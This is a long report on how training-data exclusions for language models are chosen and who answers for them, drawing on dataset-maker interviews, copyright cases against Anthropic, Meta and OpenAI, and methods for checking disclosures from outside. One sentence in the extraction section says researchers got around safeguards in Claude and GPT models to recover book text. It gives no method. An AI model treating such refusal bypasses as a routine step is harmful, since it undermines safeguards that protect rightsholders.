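Raters' working conditions matter for data quality as well as fairness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that lasting pressure on raters could change which answers they prefer, and that a reward model could then learn those changes as if they were judgments of quality. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and does not measure the effect. Outsiders could not test it on a commercial model without knowing the raters' hours, pay and workload.

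Wan and colleagues report that, for the 2024 edition of their index, several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. Such a company may still depend indirectly on human judgments if it uses another company's model to write or rate its examples.

### Training on users' chats

Conversations with users show developers what people want from a chatbot, but developers train on only some users' conversations. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used prompts from a public test page where it repeatedly notified customers that it might train on their data. It left out data from customers who had built the model into their own products. It also removed personal information and took at most 200 prompts from each user, so that a few heavy users could not dominate the data.

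These rules still left data from a narrow group of customers. More than 96% of the data was in English, and for most of the project customers had to join a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group towards the company's own networks.

Training on consumers' chats has since become common, usually with a way to opt out. Anthropic had generally not trained on them unless users sent feedback or otherwise agreed. In August 2025, it announced that it would ask everyone on its free and paid consumer plans to choose whether to allow training, using a switch set to "on" by default. It keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days if the user refuses. The change did not cover business, government or education accounts, or companies that use Claude through its developer interface.

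In principle, each user now decides whether their data is excluded from training, but the company sets the default for those who never choose. Defaults strongly affected opt-outs in Lawenda's study of websites, though people may guard their private conversations more carefully than their sites. The EU form does not require developers to publish the share of users who opt out.

It is also unclear who refuses. Lawyers and doctors with confidential work, and people who distrust technology companies, might be more likely to refuse, but the developers' public summaries give no breakdown that would confirm this. If some groups refuse more often, the mix of subjects in the data could change. In the PRISM study, older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people did, and women and non-binary people talked about gender more than men did. But every subject in the study attracted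 people from a variety of backgrounds, which is somewhat reassuring.

Thumbs-up ratings come from an even smaller group, the users who both allow training and choose to rate an answer. A developer could compare the countries, languages and conversation topics of this group with those of its other users, and publish the differences without revealing any conversation.

### Letting the public choose

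A few projects have asked the public what a model should be rewarded for. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. Anthropic then trained a small model on the rules that had support across groups with different opinions. The process excluded rules that divided those groups. Unlike most exclusion criteria, this one was public, and readers could see which suggestions had failed and by how much.

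After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. In August 2025 it reported that it had surveyed about 1,000 people from various countries and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It changed some of the rules as a result.

In both projects, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Participants could influence the written rules, but not how much weight those rules would get in training relative to other signals, such as users' clicks.

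## What interviews and court records show about who decided

Companies rarely describe publicly how their staff argued over a source or chose a filter. Researchers have learned some of this by interviewing people who build datasets, and courts have learned more by ordering companies to hand over internal messages.

### What dataset makers told interviewers

*The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) draws on interviews with 18 people who had made well-known datasets, including C4 and the image collection LAION-5B. Two thirds of the interviews were with people in the United States, and most interviewees worked at universities or non-profits. Employees of private companies were generally reluctant to talk.

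One of C4's makers explained how the team chose the word blocklist that removed many harmless pages. The team wanted to filter out pornography without defining it, so it took a public list and left it unchanged. Editing the list, this person said, would have meant "putting our own beliefs about what is and isn't bad" into the data. Using the list unchanged was also a decision, and it put its writers' beliefs into the data. The same person called the filter "very poor and boneheaded" as a way to remove pornography. The team accepted it because standard benchmarks rarely mention sex, so losing those pages probably wouldn't hurt the model.

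Nine people worked on the project that produced C4, and according to an interviewee none of them was "the dataset person". Google's lawyers refused to let the team publish the cleaned data, because Google did not want to be seen as ranking some web content above the rest, but they let the team publish instructions for recreating the dataset.

Other interviewees described decisions based on time and money. The makers of a video dataset of people assembling furniture had wanted a balance of men and women, but they had already paid for recordings that showed mostly men and did not want to discard any. Many dataset makers treated a dataset's publication or citation count as evidence of its quality. One team did not check for bias in the datasets it reused because most of them had already appeared in published papers.

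Academic publishing also discourages researchers from recording their doubts. One interviewee complained that reviewers copy a paper's stated limitations into their reasons for rejecting it. A researcher who suspects that a filter removed the wrong pages therefore has a motive to leave that doubt out of the paper, even with no trade secret to protect.

*A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) examines Common Crawl, a web archive used to build training datasets. Baack interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer for about 40 minutes each in 2023, and read its mailing list and other documents. Very few people made decisions there. Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded the archive in 2007 and was its only funder for years. Around the time OpenAI published GPT-3, Common Crawl had one employee. It estimates that it now supplies 70%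 to 90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models, but outsiders cannot check that figure for models whose developers keep their data secret.

Common Crawl's director told Baack that each crawl stops at about three billion pages because one ten times as large would reach lower-ranked pages and collect more junk. This limit is one of the largest exclusions in the chain. Common Crawl otherwise avoids judging content. The director argued that the archive's users should do the filtering, since a researcher who wants to measure hate speech, for example, needs a crawl that contains it. The staff make an exception for spam, and intervene manually when the crawler gets stuck in a network of junk sites.

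Some of the archive's gaps are unintended. Common Crawl's machines are in the United States, and many multilingual sites show visitors from there the English version. If the garden shop had its dahlia page in both Slovak and English, the crawler would probably save the English one, even though no one at Common Crawl or the shop had decided to leave out the Slovak text.

Decisions like these can cause problems that appear much later and are hard to trace. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who build AI systems for uses such as cancer detection and landslide warning. Twenty-three worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a chain of harmful effects that starts with a problem in the data, and 45.3% had experienced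 two or more in a single project.

In one example, developers trained models to detect eye disease using only clean images. The models scored well in development, but in use they failed on images with small specks of dust. Leaving out the dusty images probably looked like ordinary quality control at the time. Sambasivan and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts, and their interviewees mostly built specialised systems, so the 92% is weak evidence of how often this happens to developers of foundation models. The study is more useful for its explanation that the field rewards work on models and treats work on data as a chore.

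All three studies describe people improvising under pressure and inheriting other people's choices. The reasons for these choices are seldom published. Orr argues that documentation written afterwards makes the process look tidy and linear, which hides the points where somebody could have objected. The studies reveal little about decisions inside the leading commercial labs, because Baack deliberately did not interview the developers who use Common Crawl, and few of Orr and Crawford's interviewees worked for companies.

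### ROOTS, a corpus with named decision-makers

BigScience, a research collaboration that ran from January 2021 to May 2022, tried to make its decisions collectively and keep a record of them. It built a corpus called ROOTS and used it to train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the project began around Hugging Face and French language researchers, after the French body GENCI granted it time on a public supercomputer. More than 1,200 people eventually registered.

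*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1.6-terabyte text corpus in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Four working groups shared the main responsibilities, which were data governance, data sourcing and preparation, privacy, and law. Participants chose and documented the sources that make up 62% of the corpus, and the other 38% came from OSCAR, a collection based on Common Crawl.

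The groups worked by consensus. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, explain that before a decision went ahead, participants had to address the concerns of everyone it directly affected and everyone with relevant expertise. The working documents were public by default, so outsiders could follow some of the arguments as well as the results.

For OSCAR, native speakers of 13 languages set the limits for each filter, using a tool that showed them what a given limit would remove. The filters removed 5.2% of documents in Basque and 48.8% in Bengali. The paper credits Itziar Gonzalez-Dios with helping to choose the settings for Basque and Manan Dey for Bengali. Few other developers publish anything comparable. Ai2 names the people who curated its data but does not connect them to particular filters.

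BigScience also handled pornography differently from the C4 team. It gave native speakers written instructions to list only words that people always use in a sexual sense, and to leave out insults, medical terms, and any word for race or sexual orientation. Its filter removed a page only if the listed words made up too large a share of the text, whereas C4's blocklist rejected a page for a single word. BigScience's filter removed about 1% of documents in each language, compared with about 8% for C4's, though the percentages are not strictly comparable because the two teams filtered different collections. The instructions show that a team can define what it wants to exclude without spending years on the question.

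### What BigScience cost and left unsettled

Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to 365 people, most of whom were probably volunteers, and they acknowledge that a much smaller group could have trained a multilingual model on filtered web data. Consensus was slow. When a deadline approached and a question was still unsettled, the founding institutions, Hugging Face in particular, often put in staff time to resolve it. Two Hugging Face employees also helped manage the whole programme. Only 24 people answered a survey at the end, and most of those who suggested changes wanted more steering, more funding or the chance to join earlier.

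BigScience never became a legal entity. This made it easier for employees of technology companies to join informally, but it also left the project with no money for licence fees, so it could ask rightsholders for permission but could not pay them. A reader of the finished corpus could not guess that material was excluded for this unusual reason.

The supercomputer's schedule forced other compromises. The participants had to agree on rules for governing data while they were collecting it, though ideally they would have settled the rules first. A group led by Huu Nguyen built a tool to find and replace personal information in more than 100 languages. The project dropped it because the corpus was too large, nobody could fully assess how the tool would affect the text, and time was running out. Instead, the project used simpler rules that caught items such as email addresses and phone numbers.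 Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that these rules were far from exhaustive.

Technical rules also excluded some of the websites that participants had chosen. Participants had identified 614 websites, many of them to widen the range of countries in the corpus. The team took the pages from Common Crawl instead of fetching them itself, and 48 of the sites were missing from the archive releases it used. After extracting and cleaning the text, the team dropped every site with less than 2 megabytes left, regardless of why a participant had chosen it, and ended up with 147 datasets from this source.

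A bug caused one of the largest exclusions. The team meant to filter its computer code by length and a few similar measures, but the software also removed everything that was not under the GPL, a family of open-source licences. Laurençon and colleagues report the mistake in a single sentence. They name the person who built the code dataset, but readers learn little from the name about why the non-GPL code was left out, because nobody had decided to exclude it.

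Consent was the hardest question. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues wrote for BigScience's governance group in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022) that people and communities should be able to control whether their language data goes into public resources. They proposed a permanent organisation in which rightsholders, data hosts and others would share decisions. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) reports that BigScience put only part of this plan into practice for its ROOTS corpus. The search tool went further by letting anyone look through the sources and send feedback, while access to the full corpus stayed restricted.

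Using OSCAR conflicted with the principle of consent, because it is almost impossible to find and ask everyone who wrote a crawled page. Laurençon and colleagues give two reasons for using it anyway. Earlier models had relied on Common Crawl, so a model trained without it would have been hard to compare with them. And without OSCAR, the project had only about two thirds of the data it needed to make full use of its computing time. Naming the decision-makers and discussing the choice openly did not prevent this compromise, but it lets people who think consent should have come first see why it didn't.

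### Bartz v. Anthropic

Commercial developers have rarely volunteered accounts like this. The best evidence of their decisions comes from copyright lawsuits, where authors' lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath.

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024. According to Judge William Alsup's ruling of 23 June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of about 197,000 pirated books, in early 2021. That June, he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), an online pirate library. In 2022 the company took at least two million more from another pirate collection. Alsup found that Anthropic knew these copies were pirated.

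Alsup also wrote in the ruling that Anthropic could have bought books but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became less keen on training with pirated books, for legal reasons. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain books by other means. Turvey contacted publishers about licences but did not pursue the talks. His team bought millions of printed books instead, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

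The evidence showed that Anthropic kept pirated copies in its library even after deciding never to train on them again. A list of training data would not have shown that decision, or that the company still had the files.

Alsup ruled that fair use, an exception in US copyright law, covered training on the books and scanning the ones Anthropic had bought, but not keeping a permanent library of pirated copies. The parties settled before a trial on the pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September 2025.

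The settlement also gave authors a public list that they could search for their own books, which neither the EU nor California requires. The list covers books that Anthropic downloaded and that met the conditions for payment, but it does not show which of them the company selected for training.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Documents from the case that Richard Kadrey and other authors brought against Meta show that the decision to use LibGen was passed up through the company. Meta had first approached publishers about licences for books, but found that many did not hold the rights it wanted because these belonged to individual authors. It then turned to LibGen. In filings unsealed in January 2025, the authors' lawyers quoted an internal memo stating that Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen for Llama 3 after an "escalation to MZ", which they took to mean Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.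 One of the conditions of the approval was that Meta would not disclose its use of LibGen.

Zuckerberg testified that he hadn't really heard of LibGen. His testimony and the memo could both be true, for example if staff had asked him about pirated books in general without naming LibGen. Even with both, an outsider can't be sure exactly what he approved.

The lawyers also quoted an employee who worried that licensing even one book would weaken Meta's argument that it did not need licences. One employee's message does not prove that this worry influenced the company. If it did, Meta had a legal motive to leave licensed books out of its training data, which none of the usual explanations for exclusions would cover.

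Meta removed text from the books, and the authors also alleged that it stripped out copyright notices to conceal infringement. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this claim on 27 June 2025, reasoning that Meta could not have been concealing infringement if the training was lawful.

Two days earlier he had ruled that Meta's training on the 13 authors' books was fair use, mainly because they had not produced good evidence that the training harmed the market for their work. He stressed that the ruling covered only those authors and did not mean Meta's conduct was lawful in general. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them.

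### The deleted OpenAI datasets

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two collections called Books1 and Books2 but did not describe their contents. Authors who are suing OpenAI allege that the books came from LibGen. OpenAI told the court that it stopped training on the two collections in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because it was not using them. It also said that the two researchers who had created the collections no longer worked at the company.

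The authors suspect that OpenAI deleted the data for legal reasons. When they asked for evidence, OpenAI withdrew its explanation that it had deleted the data because they were not being used, and argued that its reasons were confidential because they involved legal advice. On 24 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion, including some with its lawyers. She found that the company had changed its position too often to keep the messages confidential. OpenAI said it would appeal. The order did not decide whether OpenAI had acted unlawfully or why it had deleted the books.

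Even a court that can compel answers may struggle to find out why a company stopped using a dataset three years earlier. The people who built the dataset had left, the data were gone, and lawyers had been involved in the discussion.

### Whose exclusions reach a court

These records warrant some caution because lawyers choose the most damaging messages to quote, and a judge who rules before trial describes evidence that no jury has tested. Most statements about Meta's motives, and nearly all those about OpenAI's, are still allegations.

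The cases are also about copyright, so they mainly show why companies took books and only incidentally why they left anything out. An author has grounds to sue a company that copied her novel, but the owner of a garden shop whose page failed a quality filter probably does not, and neither does a speaker of a dialect that a blocklist removes. Lawsuits are therefore unlikely to produce similar evidence about language thresholds or topic weights, even though these exclude far more text.

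### Who could be responsible

The interviews and court records together suggest six parties who might answer for an exclusion. Each can also point to somebody else:

| Party | What it can leave out | Whom or what it can blame |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of a crawler | Sites it never finds or ranks too low | Developers, who are free to add other sources |
| Dataset maker | Pages that its filters reject | The authors of borrowed lists, or its lawyers |
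| Data vendor | Raters it does not recruit and works it does not license | The client's instructions and budget |
| Engineer | Text below a threshold or with a low weight | Benchmarks, deadlines and managers |
| Executive | Whole sources, such as licensed books | Advice from staff and lawyers |
| Company | Anything that its staff or suppliers leave out | Its suppliers, or individual employees |

Some dataset makers told Orr and Crawford that their legal departments were responsible, and others said the people who used their data were. One who had worked on an image collection said that once a dataset is public, the community owns it. Common Crawl's engineer similarly said that users must decide what the law in their country allows.

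The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The same problem can arise with training data, as with the dahlia page. Suppose an engineer at Common Crawl chose a ranking method that made small shops less likely to be crawled, a dataset maker then copied an English threshold from another project, and a developer trained a quality classifier on encyclopedia articles. Each had a sensible reason, and none of them knew about the shop.

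Responsibility is harder to assign when two of these steps would each have removed the page on their own. The dataset maker can correctly say that the classifier would have removed the page anyway, and the developer can say the same about the threshold. If people are responsible only for outcomes that would have been different without their decision, nobody is responsible for this one. That seems wrong, because both chose a rule that predictably removes pages of this kind. It makes more sense to hold people responsible for the rules they adopt than for what happens to each page.

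The same reasoning applies to inherited rules. A team that uses a blocklist "as is" has decided to apply it, and could have read a sample of the pages the list removes. The people who wrote the list are less responsible, since they wrote it for another purpose.

### Holding the company alone responsible

The simplest approach is to hold the company that trains a model responsible for everything left out of the training data, including what its suppliers removed. The company chose those suppliers, earns money from the model, and can afford to test the data it buys or downloads. With this approach, the public also doesn't have to work out which engineer set which threshold. The EU roughly does this for disclosure, placing the duty on the provider, and Anthropic as a company agreed to pay the $1.5 billion settlement.

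Holding a company liable works well for compensation but less well for finding out what happened, because the company can pay a settlement or correct a summary without establishing who made a decision or why. OpenAI, for instance, took responsibility for the GPT-4o update without identifying who had approved it. Company liability can also give more power to lawyers, whose job is to limit risk. At Google, that meant the C4 team could not publish its dataset, although publication would have made the filter's mistakes easier to find.

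Holding the developer responsible for everything also fits some projects badly. BigScience had no legal entity to hold responsible. Common Crawl does not train models, so it would have little reason to change its ranking method, which affects nearly every developer.

### Requiring a named person to sign

A second answer is to require a named person to sign off on each major exclusion. Since 2002, US law has similarly required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports personally. For training data, the record would need to state what the exclusion removes, why, which alternatives the team tried and what share of the data is lost.

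What the requirement covers depends on the definition of "major". If only the amount of data removed counted, the requirement would cover Olmo 3's length filter, which removed about 41% of the web documents, but not its filter for "Chinese political values", which probably removed very little. The requirement should therefore also cover any rule that targets a subject, a viewpoint, a language or a group of people, however small its effect. It would have to cover the choice of sources too, because otherwise a team could avoid signing anything by never collecting the data.

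Such a rule might have helped in the known cases. Someone on the C4 team who had to sign for the blocklist would have had good reason to check what it removed. Comparing the expected and actual losses would probably have exposed the GPL bug at BigScience. A signed record from 2022 might have spared the court a long argument over why OpenAI deleted its book collections, if the company could not keep it confidential as legal advice.

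Meta's case is less encouraging. If the memo is accurate, staff sought approval from the top of the company and recorded it, but the public learned of the decision only because authors sued. A record of approval kept inside a company helps its managers and perhaps a future court, but not the people affected.

Publishing every name would create problems. Companies might make junior employees sign for decisions that executives had made, and a person who signed for a filter on a political subject could face harassment. Some people would refuse to take part in open projects, which depend on volunteers. A signature could also become a formality if one manager had to approve hundreds of filters in a week.

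Company and individual responsibility work better together than separately. The company would remain responsible to the public for all its exclusions, including inherited ones, while someone with the authority to change each major rule would sign for it internally. The company would publish the reason for each rule and the signer's role, and give the signer's name to a regulator or court on request. It would also have to keep the record as long as anyone uses the model, since the people who made the decision may leave long before then.

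## Checking a disclosure from outside

Outsiders cannot confirm that a developer excluded something from its training data just by reading the developer's record of the exclusion, even if the record is signed. Researchers have developed several ways to test such claims, but most are designed to show that a developer trained on a particular text, and it is much harder to show that the developer did not.

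### How a membership test works

Training on a text makes it less surprising to a model, and a membership test looks for this effect. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, gave an early demonstration on small models trained through Google's and Amazon's cloud services. For a language model, the test has four steps:

1. The tester feeds the text to the model and records the probability the model gives to each token.
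2. The tester averages the logarithms of these probabilities to get a score.
3. The tester estimates what the score would have been without training on the text, ideally from reference models, which are similar models that have not seen it.
4. If the real score beats the estimate by more than a chosen threshold, the tester flags the text as training data.

The third step is necessary because some texts are easy to predict. A standard copyright notice would score well in almost any model.

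Two rates describe how well a test works. The true-positive rate is the share of training texts that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. As an invented illustration, suppose a publisher tests 1,000 books, of which the developer trained on 100. The test has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
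|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Not in the training data | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 14 | 986 | 1,000 |

Nine of the 14 flags are wrong, and the other 986 results are even less useful. Before the test, each book had a 10% chance of being in the training data. A book that the test does not flag still has a 9.6% chance (95/986), so its author has learned almost nothing.

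With a more sensitive test, an unflagged book would be less likely to be in the training data. If the test caught 79% of the training books at the same false-positive rate, only 21 of the 912 unflagged books (2.3%) would be in the training data.

### How well the tests do on language models

The 5% in the example is realistic. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the 50-billion-token second stage of training for a small Olmo 2 model. They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. For comparison they had Ai2's released model, which had trained on almost the same data without the added documents. That is a better reference than any real investigator could have.

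Even so, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the main test detected only 3.8% of the new documents that the model had seen once. A refined version detected 8.8%. Without a reference model, no test detected more than 1.6%.

Texts were much easier to detect when the model had seen them repeatedly. For academic papers, the detection rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though each of the higher figures rests on only about 100 pairs. But most developers remove copies, which leaves many texts with a single exposure, the hardest case to detect. Detection also varied by type of text. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type, they caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full academic papers.

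More computing power does not solve the problem. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. Under typical training conditions, their test ranked a random training text above a random non-training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could not afford even one good reference model for a leading commercial system, and only some commercial services provide the token probabilities that the test needs.

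Collections are easier to test than single documents because small effects add up. With their near-perfect reference, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents. Even with thousands of its own articles to test, a newspaper would also need comparable articles that the developer certainly had not used. In the study, training on some academic papers raised the model's scores on papers it had never seen, and this rise was larger than the extra effect of training on a particular paper. An investigator without that comparison could accuse a developer of using a paper when it had only used similar ones.

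### Why a flag is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that stronger tests alone would not solve this problem. To persuade a judge, an author must show that the test's false-positive rate is low, which requires knowing how the same model would behave if it had not been trained on the author's text. Nobody outside the company can retrain a commercial model to find out. Some researchers compare the text with others published after the model's training ended, but newer texts mention different events and may differ in style, so a gap in scores is weak evidence that the model was trained on the author's text.

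They illustrate the difficulty with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data but keeps Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages. The model would still find the published text more likely than the Leo Osborne version, so the developer could fail the test even though it had excluded the books. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found that tests often flag items that only closely resemble training items, and warned that a company could use this to discredit an auditor in court.

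### A test for absence

*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) stresses that failing to detect a dataset is not evidence that a developer excluded it, and proposes a test that looks for absence directly. The tester starts with a reference model known not to have seen the dataset, for example because the model predates it. The tester then makes a second version by training the reference model on the dataset while teaching it to imitate the model under investigation.

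All three models rank the documents by how predictable they are. If the investigated model's ranking is closer to the original reference model's ranking than to that of the version trained on the dataset, that is evidence the developer never used the dataset. In a preliminary experiment with Wikipedia text, the rankings of two models that had not seen the text had a correlation of 0.84. After one of them was trained on the text, the correlation fell to 0.25.

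The method worked on every dataset the team tried and needs as few as 100 documents. It is the best way so far for outsiders to confirm an exclusion, but it requires token probabilities and covers only whole datasets that somebody can name and obtain. The preliminary experiment used small models, one of which had trained on the data recently, during an extra six billion tokens of training. Banaei and colleagues found that the effects of training documents fade, and that documents added early in their run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. The test might therefore wrongly clear a developer that used the data once, long before training ended, or used only a small part of it.

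### Extracting memorised text

If a model can reproduce a book, its developer will struggle to maintain that the book was excluded from the training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models in 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). In their best runs on the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% of the text almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models.

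GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so the 4.0% does not mean that OpenAI left the rest of the book out of its training data. The team tried 11 books in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. Famous books are also the easiest to recover, since many copies and quotations circulate online.

The result also depends on the method. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured how much of *The Great Gatsby*, a public-domain novel, can be extracted from the largest Llama 2 model. Taking the model's most likely continuation each time recovered 7.24% of the passages exactly. Calculating how likely the model was to produce each passage raised the figure to 20.91%. A developer that reported only the first result would make the model appear to have memorised about a third as much as the second result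 indicates.

Failing to extract a book from a model is weak evidence that the book was left out of its training data. Ahmed and colleagues note that in the lawsuits against Anthropic and Meta, neither group of plaintiffs gave the court compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Yet internal documents showed that both companies had downloaded pirated books for training.

A successful extraction is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove that the exact text was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found sequences of 50 tokens that a model could complete exactly, deleted every exact copy from its training data and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some survived in the data as near-copies or shorter fragments, and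 others followed obvious patterns, such as counting. When the team also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage, that is good evidence that it trained on those words in some form, but not that the developer used a particular copy. A model that recited a garden shop's advice on dahlias might have learned it from a magazine's reprint, so a developer that had promised to exclude the shop's website could still have kept its promise.

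### Tracing outputs to open data

If a developer has the complete training data and is willing to index it, users can search for the source of a phrase. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Ai2's models. The tool finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the rarest and shows the documents that contain them. For one Olmo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents. It takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because the index stores the text in sorted order, like a dictionary.

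The tool's makers point out that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer. A missing match proves even less, because small changes in wording can hide a source. In tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke longer passages into short, common fragments, so the true source no longer ranked first.

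Closed developers could offer the same service without releasing their data. Users would then have to trust that the index was complete, because a developer could leave out anything it wanted to hide.

### Planted markers

Authors can prepare for a dispute by planting something in their work that a model could learn only from that work. Zhang and colleagues suggest a random number, which makes it possible to calculate the false-positive rate.

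Suppose the garden shop adds a random nine-digit number to its dahlia page. Once a new model appears, the owner has it score that number and 9,999 random alternatives. If the model has never seen the number, every position in the ranking is equally likely, so the chance that the real one lands in the top 100 by luck is:

100 / 10,000 = 1%

This calculation needs no reference model, but it works only if the owner chose the number at random and nobody copied it elsewhere. If the magazine reprinted the page with the number, the result would again not show which copy the developer had used.

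A watermark spreads the marker through the text as a faint pattern in word choice. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) detected such patterns from models' answers alone, without token probabilities, in tests with four datasets and three families of models. It worked even when only about half the training data was watermarked. However, the tests used fine-tuning, where a dataset makes up a much larger share of what a model learns from than it would in pretraining. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes markers that could survive paraphrasing, but it bases its estimates of their strength on earlier studies.

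Markers do little to confirm an exclusion. The model may have trained on the number once without retaining it, or a filter may have removed the number and kept the rest of the page. Olmo 3's filters, for example, delete lines full of numbers. Markers also can't help with anything published before its author thought to plant one.

### Proofs of training data

A finished model may not contain evidence of whether a text was left out of its training data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that a developer could replace a given text with other examples at each training step and still arrive at the same model. Proof that the text was excluded would then have to come from a record of the training process.

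The simplest check would be to repeat the training and compare the results. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls this unworkable, partly because developers would not want to hand over their data and models. It would also be extremely expensive, because a government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests a procedure that needs less computation. The developer gives a trusted verifier its data, code and the versions of the model saved during training. It must also shuffle the data in an order calculated from the data themselves, so that changing one document would change the whole order. Models briefly memorize what they have just trained on, so the verifier can check whether each saved version fits the data the developer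 reports for that point. The verifier repeats only a few suspicious stretches of training. Apart from that retraining, the checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

The procedure can expose a developer that falsely claims to have used certain data. Hidden additions are harder to find because the verifier does not know what to look for. In an experiment with GPT-2, repeating one stretch of training revealed extra data equal to 5% of that stretch. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss small additions, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations. A developer that secretly trained on a novel it claimed to have excluded would probably pass the check.

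Cryptography could in principle remove the need to show anyone the data. A zero-knowledge proof shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could use one to prove that it trained a model correctly on a fixed dataset. However, according to *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), research on these proofs generally assumes that the dataset is authentic, which is often the point in dispute. Proving every training step is also slow, so *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to an authorised dataset without doing so. This is more useful to a hospital checking that a model learned from approved records than to an author checking that it learned from nothing else.

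The most promising recent proposal is a tamper-evident log. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs beside the training software. At every update, it records a fingerprint of the data and of the model, signs the entry and links it to the previous one. It also repeats randomly chosen updates to check that they match the log. Anyone with the log can then check whether a given text was in the training data, and a negative result counts as evidence that it was not. In a test with a model of about two billion parameters, logging slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

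Liu and Sharma designed the log for developers who may cheat, but it assumes that the developer can't break standard cryptography or tamper with the signing program, which runs on the developer's own machines. If the developer publishes its data, the log can certify both what it used and what it withheld. If the developer publishes only the model, the log can still show that benchmark questions were not used in training.

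Even a perfect log covers only the wording that somebody submits. It could correctly show that the shop's page was absent even if the model had trained on a paraphrase of it. It also could not show what the model had learned indirectly, from synthetic data written by another model trained on the page. A log can't be made after training has finished, so models already on the market without one can't be checked this way.

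### What an inspector could see

A regulator or independent auditor with access to the data and the filter code would need none of these indirect methods. The table compares what each kind of check requires with what it can establish about an exclusion:

| Check | What it requires | What it can show about an exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Membership test | Token probabilities and a close reference model | Almost nothing for a single text |
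| Test for absence | Token probabilities and a model that never saw the data | Some evidence for a whole named dataset |
| Extraction | Access to the model | A false claim, if the model recites long passages |
| Output tracing | A complete index of the training data | A false claim, if the index contains the text |
| Planted marker | A marker published before the crawl | A false claim, with a known error rate |
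| Training log | The developer's cooperation and a secure signing program | The absence of exact wording |
| Inspection | Data, code and skilled staff | The effect of a filter, and often the reason for a particular loss |

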